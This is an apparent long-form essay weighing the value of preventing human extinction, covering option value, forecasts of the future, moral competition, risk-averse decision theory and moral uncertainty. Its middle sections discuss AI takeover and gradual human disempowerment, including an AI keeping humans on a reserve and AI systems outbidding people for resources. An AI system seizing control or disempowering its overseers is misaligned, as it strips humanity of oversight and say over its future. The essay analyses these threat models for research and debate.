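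They add that the option of leaving the decision to later people is worth more to some people than to others. Two people might both say they are uncertain whether the future will be good. If one trusts later people but doesn't know which moral view is right, she can expect them to settle the question and act on the answer. The other, who doubts that later people will be altruistic, gains nothing by leaving the decision to them.

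Jacy Reese Anthis makes a stronger criticism in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy, 2022), where he calls the argument circular. The case against preventing extinction is mainly that humanity will use its options badly, so supporters of the argument can't assume that it will use them well. He also doubts that a technologically advanced civilisation would have an "off switch". For example, people could not easily recall spacecraft that copy themselves and spread from star to star. He accepts that a surviving civilisation could take many more forms than an extinct one, which gives anyone who wants to keep a wide range of possibilities some reason to prefer survival.

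A partial reply to all these critics is that people who can end a bad future may also be able to improve it, an option the calculation has so far left out. If they could turn a future worth −12 into one worth +10, survival would be worth 11q − 1, which is positive if q is more than one eleventh. This lowers the q required, but people would still need the power and the will to improve a bad future.

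Lukas Gloor, whose writing on downside-focused views the post quotes at length, also thinks some option value remains despite the objection. His reason is that our descendants will know more about the world and may discover something that changes how we think about suffering. He thinks this makes preventing extinction considerably more important than it would otherwise be. But he rejects the claim that even a credence of 1 to 20 per cent in views that emphasise creating good lives is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. He argues that by the time careful and compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

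### Will the future be good?

How much the option matters depends on how good the future would be without it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spreading across space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and many small wild animals may too. Their model gave a positive total when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but a negative total when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals far more weight. For example, an animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts for a hundredth as much as a human when the square root is used, instead of a ten-thousandth. They caution that the model rests on many uncertain assumptions.

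They put more trust in an argument about what powerful people in the future will want. Such people may share the values we would reach on reflection, or they may care about things that don't matter to us, but there are so many possible values that they are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we want. A society obsessed with building monuments, for example, would have no particular wish to make anyone miserable. People will therefore probably put much more effort into creating what we value than into creating what we hate.

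The weakness of this argument is that people can do enormous harm without wanting to, as they do in factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this and think digital minds used as tools might also suffer as a side effect. But they expect deliberate efforts to outweigh side effects, because with the same resources, minds designed to be happy could produce far more happiness than minds designed for work would produce suffering. They conclude that settling space looks good in expectation on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not the overwhelming majority, and bad only on strongly downside-focused views.

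Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered too few of the arguments, and cites Anthony DiGiovanni's rebuttal to them. One argument on Anthis's list is that good things may be more complicated than bad ones, and so harder to produce. Pain alone can make a life terrible, while a good life may need freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else. Suppose one future in ten gets everything right and is worth +10, and the other nine are each worth −2. The average is −0.8, even though nobody wanted a bad future. But if the best future is worth +100, the average rises to 8.2. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic because they expect a gap of this kind, with good futures containing much more value than bad ones contain disvalue.

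Anthis also worries that most future minds may be powerless, and that people might torture digital minds to threaten a rival who cares about them. He scored arguments on both sides and tried several ways of combining his own and other people's scores. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often the scoring gave each result, not how likely the future is to be good or bad, and he advises readers to take all such figures with "golf balls of salt".

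Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, thinks we cannot assign a precise probability to the future being good. He criticises an argument by Paul Christiano that the people who care most about the future will shape it most, and that their values will mostly be decent. Crawford's model gives an optimistic result with only two groups. If decent people who care about the long term begin as 1 per cent of the population and spread their values 50 per cent faster than everyone else each year, they make up 60 per cent within ten years. Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the future. They begin as 0.2 per cent of the population and spread their values 20 per cent faster than the decent group, whose share then peaks at just over 20 per cent and declines.

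Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, so the model shows only that caring about the future doesn't guarantee a good one. DiGiovanni seems to have similar doubts. When David Mathers wrote in Tremlett's thread that he had no idea how to vote, DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. Someone who can't estimate how well the future will go probably can't estimate q either, which makes the option-value argument hard to use, even though deep uncertainty seems like the best reason to wait and learn.

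Even a pessimist about humanity's future should want humanity to survive if the alternative is bad enough and likely enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humanity died out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle space instead, and they think this would probably be worse by our values. Suppose human settlement is worth −10, non-human settlement −15, and no settlement 0. If extinction leads to non-human settlement half the time, its expected value is −7.5, so survival is worse by only 2.5. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, its expected value is −12, and survival is better.

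Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough estimate assumes a 20 per cent chance that the universe contains many beings we would care about. In that case, a quarter of altruistic resources would go towards reducing what is bad for them. They also assume that people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on malicious ones. For every unit of resources spent on malice, the expected amount spent on relief is

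40 × 20% × 25% = 2 units.

Humanity would prevent twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused. At a ratio of 20 to 1 the two amounts would be equal, and at 10 to 1 humanity would cause twice as much as it prevented. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their inputs "wild guesses", and the calculation leaves out harm that people cause through indifference.

### Surviving without a choice

Survival preserves options only if people can still use them. Lock-in is an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power are very hard to change. Humanity might then last for millions of years without another chance to choose. A permanent dictatorship, like extinction, is therefore an absorbing state, meaning one that humanity can't leave. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes DiGiovanni, who gives two other ways this could happen. People might settle distant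 parts of space before they have reflected enough, and then be too far apart to coordinate, or AI might permanently disempower humans.

Robi Rahman argued in Tremlett's thread that we should concentrate on survival now, because some dangerous technologies are most likely to kill us soon after someone invents them, and we will have more time to improve the future later. He also gave a counterargument, which is that the main such technology is superintelligent AI, and its arrival might also be when people settle which values will govern the future. An essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that events with such lasting effects are likely soon. If so, we may have much less time to learn than the long reflection requires.

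The first example shows what this does to the case for survival. The good future is again worth +10 and the bad one −8, and later people would always end a bad future if they could. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 75 per cent chance that lock-in makes either future permanent before anyone has learned enough to choose. Survival is then worth

1 + 4 × 25% = 2.

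Eliminating the risk of extinction would add 0.2 to the expected value, while reducing the chance of lock-in from 75 to 65 per cent would add 0.36. If the chance of lock-in starts at only 10 per cent, survival is worth 4.6, so eliminating the risk of extinction would add 0.46, while eliminating the risk of lock-in would still add 0.36.

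## Disempowerment and the competition between value systems

Lock-in can leave humanity alive but with no say over its future. Forethought gives the example of an AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, as people have done with giant pandas. Pandas survive, but their preferences affect the world only through people who like pandas. Forethought counts the same outcome for humanity as an existential catastrophe.

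Disempowerment is grouped with extinction because a value shapes the future only if someone who holds it has the power to act on it. If the opponents of slavery can no longer pass or enforce laws, slavery may return whether they are dead or just powerless. The difference between death and powerlessness is enormous to the opponents themselves, and moral views disagree about how much it counts.

### Pandas and battery hens

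To see how four views would compare the two outcomes, suppose an AI takes control and lets everyone alive today live out their lives in comfort. It then keeps a million people at a time on a reserve for ten million years, and each person lives for 100 years. That makes 10^11 future lives, compared with the 10^16 we might expect if humanity stayed in control.

On the total view, the reserve is almost as bad as extinction if the AI creates nothing else of value, because it loses 99.999 per cent of the future lives that extinction would. But if the AI also filled other planets with 10^16 happy beings, someone who holds the total view would have little reason to mind who was in charge. Forethought similarly argues that an immortal dictator's society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. It doubts that the dictator would inevitably come to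 want what is good, since they might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind.

On a person-affecting view, extinction is far worse than a takeover that leaves humanity alive in a reserve, because extinction would cut short eight billion lives that the takeover would spare. Under such a takeover, people alive now would lose their hopes for humanity and their say in public affairs, but they would keep their families and their health. If the takeover came after they had died, they would lose even less.

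A view centred on self-government values people deciding their own future, whatever they decide. They can't do this if they are extinct or kept on the reserve, so on this view the reserve's comfort doesn't make it better than extinction. Someone who thinks subjection is bad in itself, and worse than a mere lack of freedom, would even prefer extinction. One reason to prefer the reserve is that captives may still choose their work and friends, and another is that they might one day escape. Supporters of the self-government view also have to explain how much the average person would lose, since most people already have almost no say over humanity's future.

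On a suffering-focused view, it matters whether the captives live like pandas or like farm animals. Tom Gardiner wrote in Tremlett's thread that, from a battery hen's perspective, it would have been much better if its distant ancestors had lost their ecological niche before people could domesticate them. On this view, cruel captivity is far worse than extinction, while comfortable captivity is at most slightly worse. If the same AI would control the universe in either case, its treatment of other minds probably matters more than the fate of a million humans.

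Sharmake's pairing of extinction with disempowerment therefore best fits the view centred on self-government. The total view ranks the two about equal only if whoever takes over wastes the future, and a suffering-focused view does so only if the disempowered people are comfortable.

### Why surviving moralities might favour survival

Sharmake argued that competition between moral systems explains why so many of them oppose extinction and disempowerment. A moral system influences the world only through the people who hold it, so it loses its influence if they die out or lose power. The systems that still have influence later will therefore mostly be ones whose holders survived and kept some power. People who aim to do this are more likely to succeed, so surviving systems will tend to include survival among their goals.

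Unlike instrumental convergence, this process doesn't require anyone to work out that survival is useful. Suppose two moral views start with 1,024 followers each. Followers of the first raise enough children in their view to replace themselves, while followers of the second see less point in continuing, and their numbers halve every generation. After ten generations the second view has one follower left, and nearly everyone favours continuing.

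*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process in culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed human hosts. Practical knowledge such as recipes often spread because it helped the communities that had it. Customs that severely damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The paper calls this an imperfect guardrail, because a harmful ideology can last if it offers its followers something in return or exploits their psychological weaknesses.

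However, the process explains less than Sharmake needs, because views also spread by persuasion. A celibate order can last for centuries by recruiting, and a martyr's death may win converts. The group in the example would not shrink if it recruited enough outsiders each generation to make up its losses.

A bigger gap is that humanity has never died out, so no moral view has lost its followers because it was indifferent to human extinction. Competition between communities can explain why people want their own community to last, but caring about the species takes a further step, perhaps the thought that no community can outlive it.

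Competition also does not favour caution in general. Communities that seek land, wealth and converts may outcompete those that only protect what they have. If so, the moral views that survive should encourage ambition as well as wariness of disaster. This gives little support to niplav's claim that many moral views give much more weight to downsides than upsides.

Sharmake presented the explanation as part of a "moral relativist multiverse", in which infinitely many moral systems are correct. The explanation doesn't depend on this assumption, because a view with no living followers has no influence whether one morality is correct, or many, or none.

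### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

If most moral views favour survival because the others lost their followers, the agreement is not evidence that survival is good. Similarly, English is widespread largely because of where its speakers sailed, settled and traded, and its spread doesn't show that its grammar is best. The loss of rival moral views doesn't show that survival is bad, but anyone who had treated the agreement as a sign of truth should now give it less weight.

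In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses a related worry to argue against moral realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. The first item on her list of widely shared judgements is that we have a reason to do what promotes our own survival. Animals with the opposite tendency would run off cliffs and seek out predators, so they would leave few descendants. She thinks natural selection shaped basic motives, many of which we share with other animals, and that these motives shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might regard our own survival as good only so far as it helped the community.

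Realists then have to say how evolution relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and who could arrive only by luck. She argues that careful reflection doesn't help, because we can test our value judgements only against other value judgements, which evolution has also influenced.

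In Street's account, people who judged survival worth pursuing kept away from danger, and they would have done so whether or not the judgement was true. She thinks this account is simpler and explains the evidence better than the idea that our ancestors did better because they could recognise what was truly good, which is the obvious explanation if our evolved values are related to the truth about what is good.

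Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, defends realism with what he calls a pre-established harmony. Skarsaune points out in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that this defends realism only on the assumption that survival is good. If it is, evolution has pushed us towards valuing something that is valuable, even though none of our ancestors had to detect its value. This may reassure a realist who already believes that survival is good, but it can't persuade someone who is asking whether it is.

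Skarsaune starts from a different assumption, that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Our ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued them more vigorously and had more descendants. Evolution therefore led us to enjoy these things, and we came to value them because we enjoy them. If pleasure is good, most of what we came to value is good too. If it isn't, Skarsaune concedes that many or most of our value judgements are probably false, but thinks realists can accept this.

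This reply doesn't assume that survival is good, but it supports survival only when life is pleasant enough to be worth its pains. A realist who relies on it still needs some reason to think that future lives will go well.

Street's challenge is also harder to apply to humanity than to individuals. Evolution easily explains why people protect themselves and their children, but less easily explains why they would want strangers to exist in a million years. A critic would have to show that this wish grew out of the urge to protect themselves and their children. The challenge is less of a problem for people who aren't realists. Street thinks value depends on our attitudes. On the version of that view she uses as an illustration, someone who still wants humanity to survive after careful reflection has a reason to protect it, wherever the wish came from.

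### Survival can be shared, power less so

Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Humanity's survival isn't rival, because a Buddhist, a socialist and a libertarian can all benefit from it without reducing the benefit to one another.

A telescope that gives early warning of asteroids makes everyone more able to shape the future, but one group can increase its share of influence only by reducing someone else's. In Tremlett's thread, Ozzie Gooen worried that much work on improving the future would look like a contest for these shares. If utilitarians captured 5 per cent more of the universe for their aims, he wrote, others would have 5 per cent less. He was scared of other communities starting to think this way, and thought it made sense to study a lot of the subject in private.

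Each group therefore means something different by avoiding disempowerment. If one religion gained permanent control of the world, its followers would have secured their future at the expense of everyone else's. All the groups could oppose a takeover by an AI that served none of them, but their agreement is much narrower than it first appears.

Rivalry over power can weaken the agreement about extinction. Suppose three equally powerful groups could divide the future equally, but one considers seizing control. Its attempt would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 40 per cent chance of losing everything to a rival, and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills everyone. If the group sees a future under its rivals as worthless, sharing is worth a third of the best outcome to it, while the attempt has an expected value of half. The group still strongly prefers to avoid extinction,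 but it considers extinction no worse than defeat.

Now suppose the group thinks a future under its rivals would be 80 per cent as good as its own. Sharing is then worth

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.87,

while the attempt is worth

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82.

The group now does better by sharing. The break-even point is 62.5 per cent, so whether this group keeps the peace depends on how much good it sees in its rivals' values. Most people probably see some good in them, since even bitter opponents tend to want healthy children and an end to famine.

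### What competition can wear away

People could lose what they value even if nobody seizes power. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways unrestrained competition could cause this while technology continued to advance. In one, minds running on computers hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but contains no conscious beings. In the other, beings who spend time on humour, love, games and art lose out to beings who only work and multiply.

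A small disadvantage in growth can leave a group with little influence if it lasts long enough. Suppose the workers and the art lovers start out equally numerous, and the workers grow by 2 per cent a year and the art lovers by 1 per cent. After 500 years there are about 138 workers for every art lover. There are more art lovers than at the start, but if influence is proportional to numbers, they have less than 1 per cent of it.

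Competition favours moral systems whose holders stay alive and powerful, but it doesn't preserve what those people wanted to survive for. A community might win by abandoning those things one at a time, which is a problem for anyone who finds Sharmake's account of competition comforting.

Bostrom proposes global coordination as a remedy. He uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government strong enough to prevent challenges to its authority. A singleton could change which ways of life are competitive, for instance by taxing the pure workers and subsidising the art lovers. In *What is a Singleton?* he writes that there is no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions.

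He also sees a major risk in a singleton, because if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals, which limits the damage. Competition can therefore correct mistakes as well as erode what people value. Ending it would require creating the kind of power that every group fears in another's hands.

### Losing influence without a takeover

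Kulveit and colleagues apply this concern to AI. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI improved only gradually and no system ever tried to seize power. Governments and markets serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people the money they use to direct what businesses produce.

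States depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be able to do the same. If AI also did the work of the police and army, the government would have less reason to fear a revolt or a refusal to obey orders.

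Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens who live on state payments have little to bargain with and would depend even more on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could meanwhile use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people might be richer than today but control a shrinking share of a growing economy, until almost all activity served purposes unrelated to them. In the more severe one, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think even the milder version would be an enormous loss of human potential. Someone with a person-affecting view might well disagree, if everyone who lived through it was comfortable.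 The severe version could end in extinction, which almost every view would count as a disaster.

If the argument is right, competition would also favour different moral systems. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers usually destroyed itself. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI systems could keep an ideology going, it could do far more harm to people and still spread. Sharmake's explanation would then predict moralities that favour looking after computers, and would give no reason to expect moralities to favour keeping humans alive once they could spread without them.

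*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption matters because if progress stopped while employers and governments still needed people for some essential work, people would keep part of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also have to assume that people won't coordinate in time. They give reasons why coordination would be difficult, such as the pressure on each company and country to keep up with its rivals, but these don't show that it would be impossible.

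In Tremlett's thread, Cameron Holmes thought that AI safety work would probably prevent extinction but that gradual disempowerment would be extremely hard to stop. He compared the outcomes to exam grades, with avoiding extinction as a pass and a flourishing future as an A. Greg Colbourn asked whether total disempowerment would eventually lead to extinction, and argued that people without the A would still die, only more slowly. Holmes thought AI systems might value human lives enough to keep people alive without giving them a good future, but he moved slightly towards Colbourn's view. If Colbourn is right, the two dangers differ mainly in timing, and people who care only about preventing extinction should also worry about disempowerment.

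### When the successor is an AI

The question is harder if AI systems replace humans. The debate statement did not count this as extinction, but William Kiely did. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted roughly by the official definition. He thought most existential risk from AI would not involve human extinction, and that even where it did, the AI would often remain as an intelligence able to go out and act in the universe. He therefore classed nearly all work on that risk as improving the future, and thought extinction in the official sense was mainly a danger from war. Someone who shared his forecast but used Kiely's definition could have counted the same work as preventing extinction.

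Cotton-Barratt had a second objection to Tremlett's idea of counting a takeover by AI without moral value as extinction. He asked what would happen if some small component of the AI had a little moral value. On a strict reading, that would be enough for "we" to count as surviving, even if every human died.

People want different things from a successor, so no definition can settle this. Someone who holds the total view could welcome happy AI systems, just as they could welcome descendants with alien minds, but someone who accepts Frick's and Cohen's arguments for conserving humanity could welcome neither. Someone who wants justice might need the AI systems to treat each other fairly, and on a person-affecting view, only what happened to the people they replaced would matter.

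## Choosing under risk and under moral uncertainty

Nobody knows what will happen if humanity survives, and few people are certain which moral view to judge it by. Neither kind of uncertainty necessarily gives us a reason to prevent extinction. Caution can favour extinction, even though it seems wise to be cautious when so much is at stake. If we can't tell which moral view is right, it seems sensible to do what most of them support, but that may still not be the best choice.

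### Caution about the worst outcomes

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 species on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

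The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the best-known theory that allows this choice. To value an option, she starts with its worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by r(p). The probability of doing at least that well is p, and the function r describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected value, which standard decision theory uses. If r(p) = p², an even chance has a weight of only a quarter, so Sheila values the second reserve at 25 species and goes to the first.

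This function gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks giving the worse half five times as much weight is not unreasonable, but close to the limit.

This kind of caution depends on where extinction ranks among the possible outcomes. Unlike the extra weight on downsides in niplav's argument, it doesn't depend on where we put zero on the scale of value. If every outcome were worth 1,000 more, every option would be worth 1,000 more and no choice would change.

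Suppose extinction is the worst of them. It has a probability of 10 per cent and is worth 0, an ordinary future has a probability of 80 per cent and is worth 10, and a flourishing future has a probability of 10 per cent and is worth 20. We can move one percentage point of probability from extinction to the ordinary future, or from the ordinary future to the flourishing one. Each adds 0.1 to the expected value. With r(p) = p², the starting value is

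0.9² × 10 + 0.1² × 10 = 8.2.

Preventing extinction raises this to 8.381 and improving the future raises it to 8.221, so the gain from preventing extinction is almost nine times as large. Buchak reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 lecture, which Pettigrew summarises. She argued that we should spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on the health of people alive now, but on their health rather than on trying to make a wonderful long-term future more likely.

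The result changes if survival could lead to something worse than extinction. Suppose survival has an 80 per cent chance of a future worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth −20, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +4. With r(p) = p², it is

−20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8,

so a cautious person prefers extinction. They would favour survival only if the good future had a probability of about 82 per cent or more, compared with 67 per cent for someone who goes by expected value.

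### The Quiet End Foundation

Pettigrew applies this reasoning to a choice between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and improve the future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to end humanity painlessly. He revised the numbers in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), where the unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

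| Future | Value | Probability if nobody donates |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99 per cent |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities change in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation. If the same money could save a hundred young children from a fatal illness, it would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life. But if r(p) = p^1.5, which is less cautious than p², the Quiet End Foundation is the best choice and the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing.

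A cautious person prefers extinction in this model mainly because they almost ignore the happy future, and less because they give more weight to the miserable one. In the expected value calculation, the happy future contributes +10^14 and the miserable future −10^12. With r(p) = p^1.5, the weight of the happy future falls by a factor of about 300, while the weight of the miserable future rises by half. The happy future then contributes about +3 × 10^11 and the miserable future about −1.5 × 10^12. Mogensen finds that extinction beats survival whenever the exponent is above about 1.38.

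Pettigrew also argues that people who are not cautious themselves should choose the Quiet End Foundation. He considers the leader of eight roped climbers, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch without consulting the others. Five would want to go on and three to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that might seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak's own rule is stricter. She thinks that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. Most people seem to be fairly cautious about risk, and if future people are too, either rule could require everyone to act cautiously on their behalf.

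Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. In the first paper, he hopes the argument is wrong but admits he hasn't found the mistake, and says the argument's existence casts doubt on similar arguments for longtermism. In the second, he writes of his overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know", and hopes readers will think harder about risk without redirecting their donations.

His result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends on how good the best future is and how cautious the donor is. If art and science made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would switch to the Happy Future Fund, but a donor with an exponent of 1.6 would not switch even if that future were eight times as good.

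### Why a cautious person might still choose survival

Some critics reject Buchak's theory itself. Suppose Sheila must also choose between a second pair of reserves, and the second risky reserve has 100 species if the first has none, and none if the first has 100. She would see 98 species by playing safe both times, but is sure to see 100 if she takes both risks. Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about the second choice in advance, she can see that the risks cancel out, and Buchak's theory then recommends taking both. If she doesn't know, he thinks she is no more irrational than someone who makes a bet, changes their mind because of new evidence, and then makes a second bet, so that they are sure to lose money overall.

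Sheila's caution may also have a simpler explanation. A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* thought her choice made sense without Buchak's theory, and mentioned how she might feel if she saw no birds. If disappointment makes that outcome worth −3 rather than 0, the risky reserve is worth only 48.5 on average, so she should avoid it. Disappointment would not justify caution about the far future in Pettigrew's model, because the values he assigns to outcomes already include everyone's pleasure and pain.

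There are also objections to using other people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest that the lead climber should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is in general.

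They add that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. She can instead wait and have a different child in her stable thirties, who is sure to be fairly content but will grow up to love risk. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have waited, and if she has the risk-loving child, that child's attitude implies that she should have had a child earlier.

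Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk solves this kind of problem. We can't work out how good a gamble is for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes. We could add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply caution to the total, but we might then choose an option that everyone affected would have rejected for themselves. Pettigrew replies that any plausible decision theory can have the same result if it values outcomes by their total welfare.

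These objections don't help someone who is cautious on their own account and would choose extinction for that reason. But extinction is risky too. If AI killed everyone, it might go on to fill space with suffering. In the example where survival was worth −0.8, extinction was certain to be worth 0. Suppose it instead has a 10 per cent chance of leading to something worth −20. Its risk-weighted value is then

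−20 + 0.9² × 20 = −3.8,

and the cautious person prefers survival. A chance of just over 2 per cent would be enough.

Even if nothing bad could follow extinction, nobody knows how much happiness and suffering there is elsewhere in the universe. Mogensen shows that this ignorance makes cautious people choose more like everyone else. Suppose that, whatever we do, the rest of the universe has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 20 per cent chance of being worth +1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −1,000. With r(p) = p², the universe as a whole has a risk-weighted value of about −318 if humanity survives and −320 if it doesn't, so the cautious person now prefers survival. When Mogensen adds such a background to Pettigrew's model, with 10^25 in place of 1,000, the cautious person prefers survival even with an exponent of 21.

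A drawback of this reply is that it makes a choice about humanity depend on guesses about aliens that we can't affect. Forethought found the same consequence absurd when it followed from a ceiling on value. Mogensen notes that standard decision theory may have this consequence too. A natural extension of its axioms requires a limit on how much weight any outcome can have, even though the amount of good in the world seems to have no limit. If weight rises with the amount of good along a suitable S-shaped curve, a person would be cautious if the universe as a whole were good and would gamble if it were bad.

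A more practical reply is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future than ending humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention working against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. For any given cut in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, however cautious we are. In the example, lowering the chance of the bad future from 20 to 18 per cent makes survival worth

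−20 + 0.82² × 30 ≈ 0.17,

which is already better than extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, and a violent attempt could backfire by leaving survivors in a worse world.

But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't think caution always favours delay. They imagine that our planet and another both have a 70 per cent chance of becoming a utopia, worth +100, and a 30 per cent chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100, and that both will turn out the same way. A cautious person would rather neither civilisation existed. Humanity could end itself now, or it could wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it stop the other civilisation from arising, and then die out. With r(p) = p², ending now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Waiting halves the other planet's chance of becoming a dystopia, but it also lowers its chance of becoming a utopia from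 70 to 35 per cent. On Buchak's theory, the smaller chance of utopia matters more. So the option value of survival can be negative for a cautious person, whereas someone who only wanted to prevent suffering would have reason to wait.

### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

In practice, caution often makes people less interested in preventing extinction, whether or not they worry that the future will be miserable. They would rather give to a charity that almost certainly saves a few lives than to one that almost certainly achieves nothing but might save everyone. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that this preference makes sense only for people who are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves, rather than in how well the world goes.

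Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die, which is the worst thing that could happen, and a donation would lower this by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the donation saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to their own difference squares the one-in-a-million chance and values the donation at 0.008 of a life, so a gift of mosquito nets with a 9 per cent chance of saving one person would be about as attractive. A donor who applies the same function to the state of the world compares the chance of survival before and after:

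(0.900001² − 0.9²) × 8 billion ≈ 14,400 lives.

Caution makes the donation almost worthless to the first donor and nearly twice as valuable as its expected value to the second.

Greaves and colleagues argue that the first donor's attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. It can also be self-defeating when many people share it. Suppose a million donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 2,000. If each wants to be confident of making a difference, they will all choose the first option and save a million people, but they would almost certainly save close to two million if they all took the chance.

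Chances of preventing extinction don't average out in the same way, because humanity either survives or doesn't. But we still have to ask whose risk it is. Greaves and colleagues imagine a man called Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and 14 will die. If Jon cares most about the difference he makes, he will hope that it is severe. They don't think benevolence can justify wanting to make a difference, but they allow that other considerations, such as the wish for a meaningful life, might.

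### Which moral view to follow

Suppose a person knows the probability of each outcome but not which moral view is correct, and must choose between preventing extinction and helping people alive now. The percentages below are the person's credences, or how likely they think each view is to be correct. The scores show how good each project would be if that view were correct.

| Moral view | Credence | Preventing extinction | Helping present people |
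|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 20% | +1,000 | +1 |
| Person-affecting view | 50% | +5 | +8 |
| Suffering-focused view | 30% | −50 | +4 |

The simplest rule is to follow the view we find most credible. For this person, that is the person-affecting view, so they should help people alive now. The rule ignores how much is at stake on the other views, and its result depends on how we divide views up. If we split the person-affecting view into three equally credible versions and the suffering-focused view into two, none of these versions has a credence above 17 per cent. The total view then becomes the most credible at 20 per cent, so under this rule the person should prevent extinction, although they have not changed their mind.

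A second rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option, and we average it across views in the same way as we average value across outcomes. Mogensen thinks this is arguably the dominant approach among philosophers who believe that moral uncertainty affects what we ought to do, at least when we can compare the views' scores. Here, preventing extinction scores

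0.2 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × (−50) = 187.5,

and helping people alive now scores

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4.

Preventing extinction wins by a wide margin, even though two of the three views, which together have 80 per cent of the credence, favour helping people alive now.

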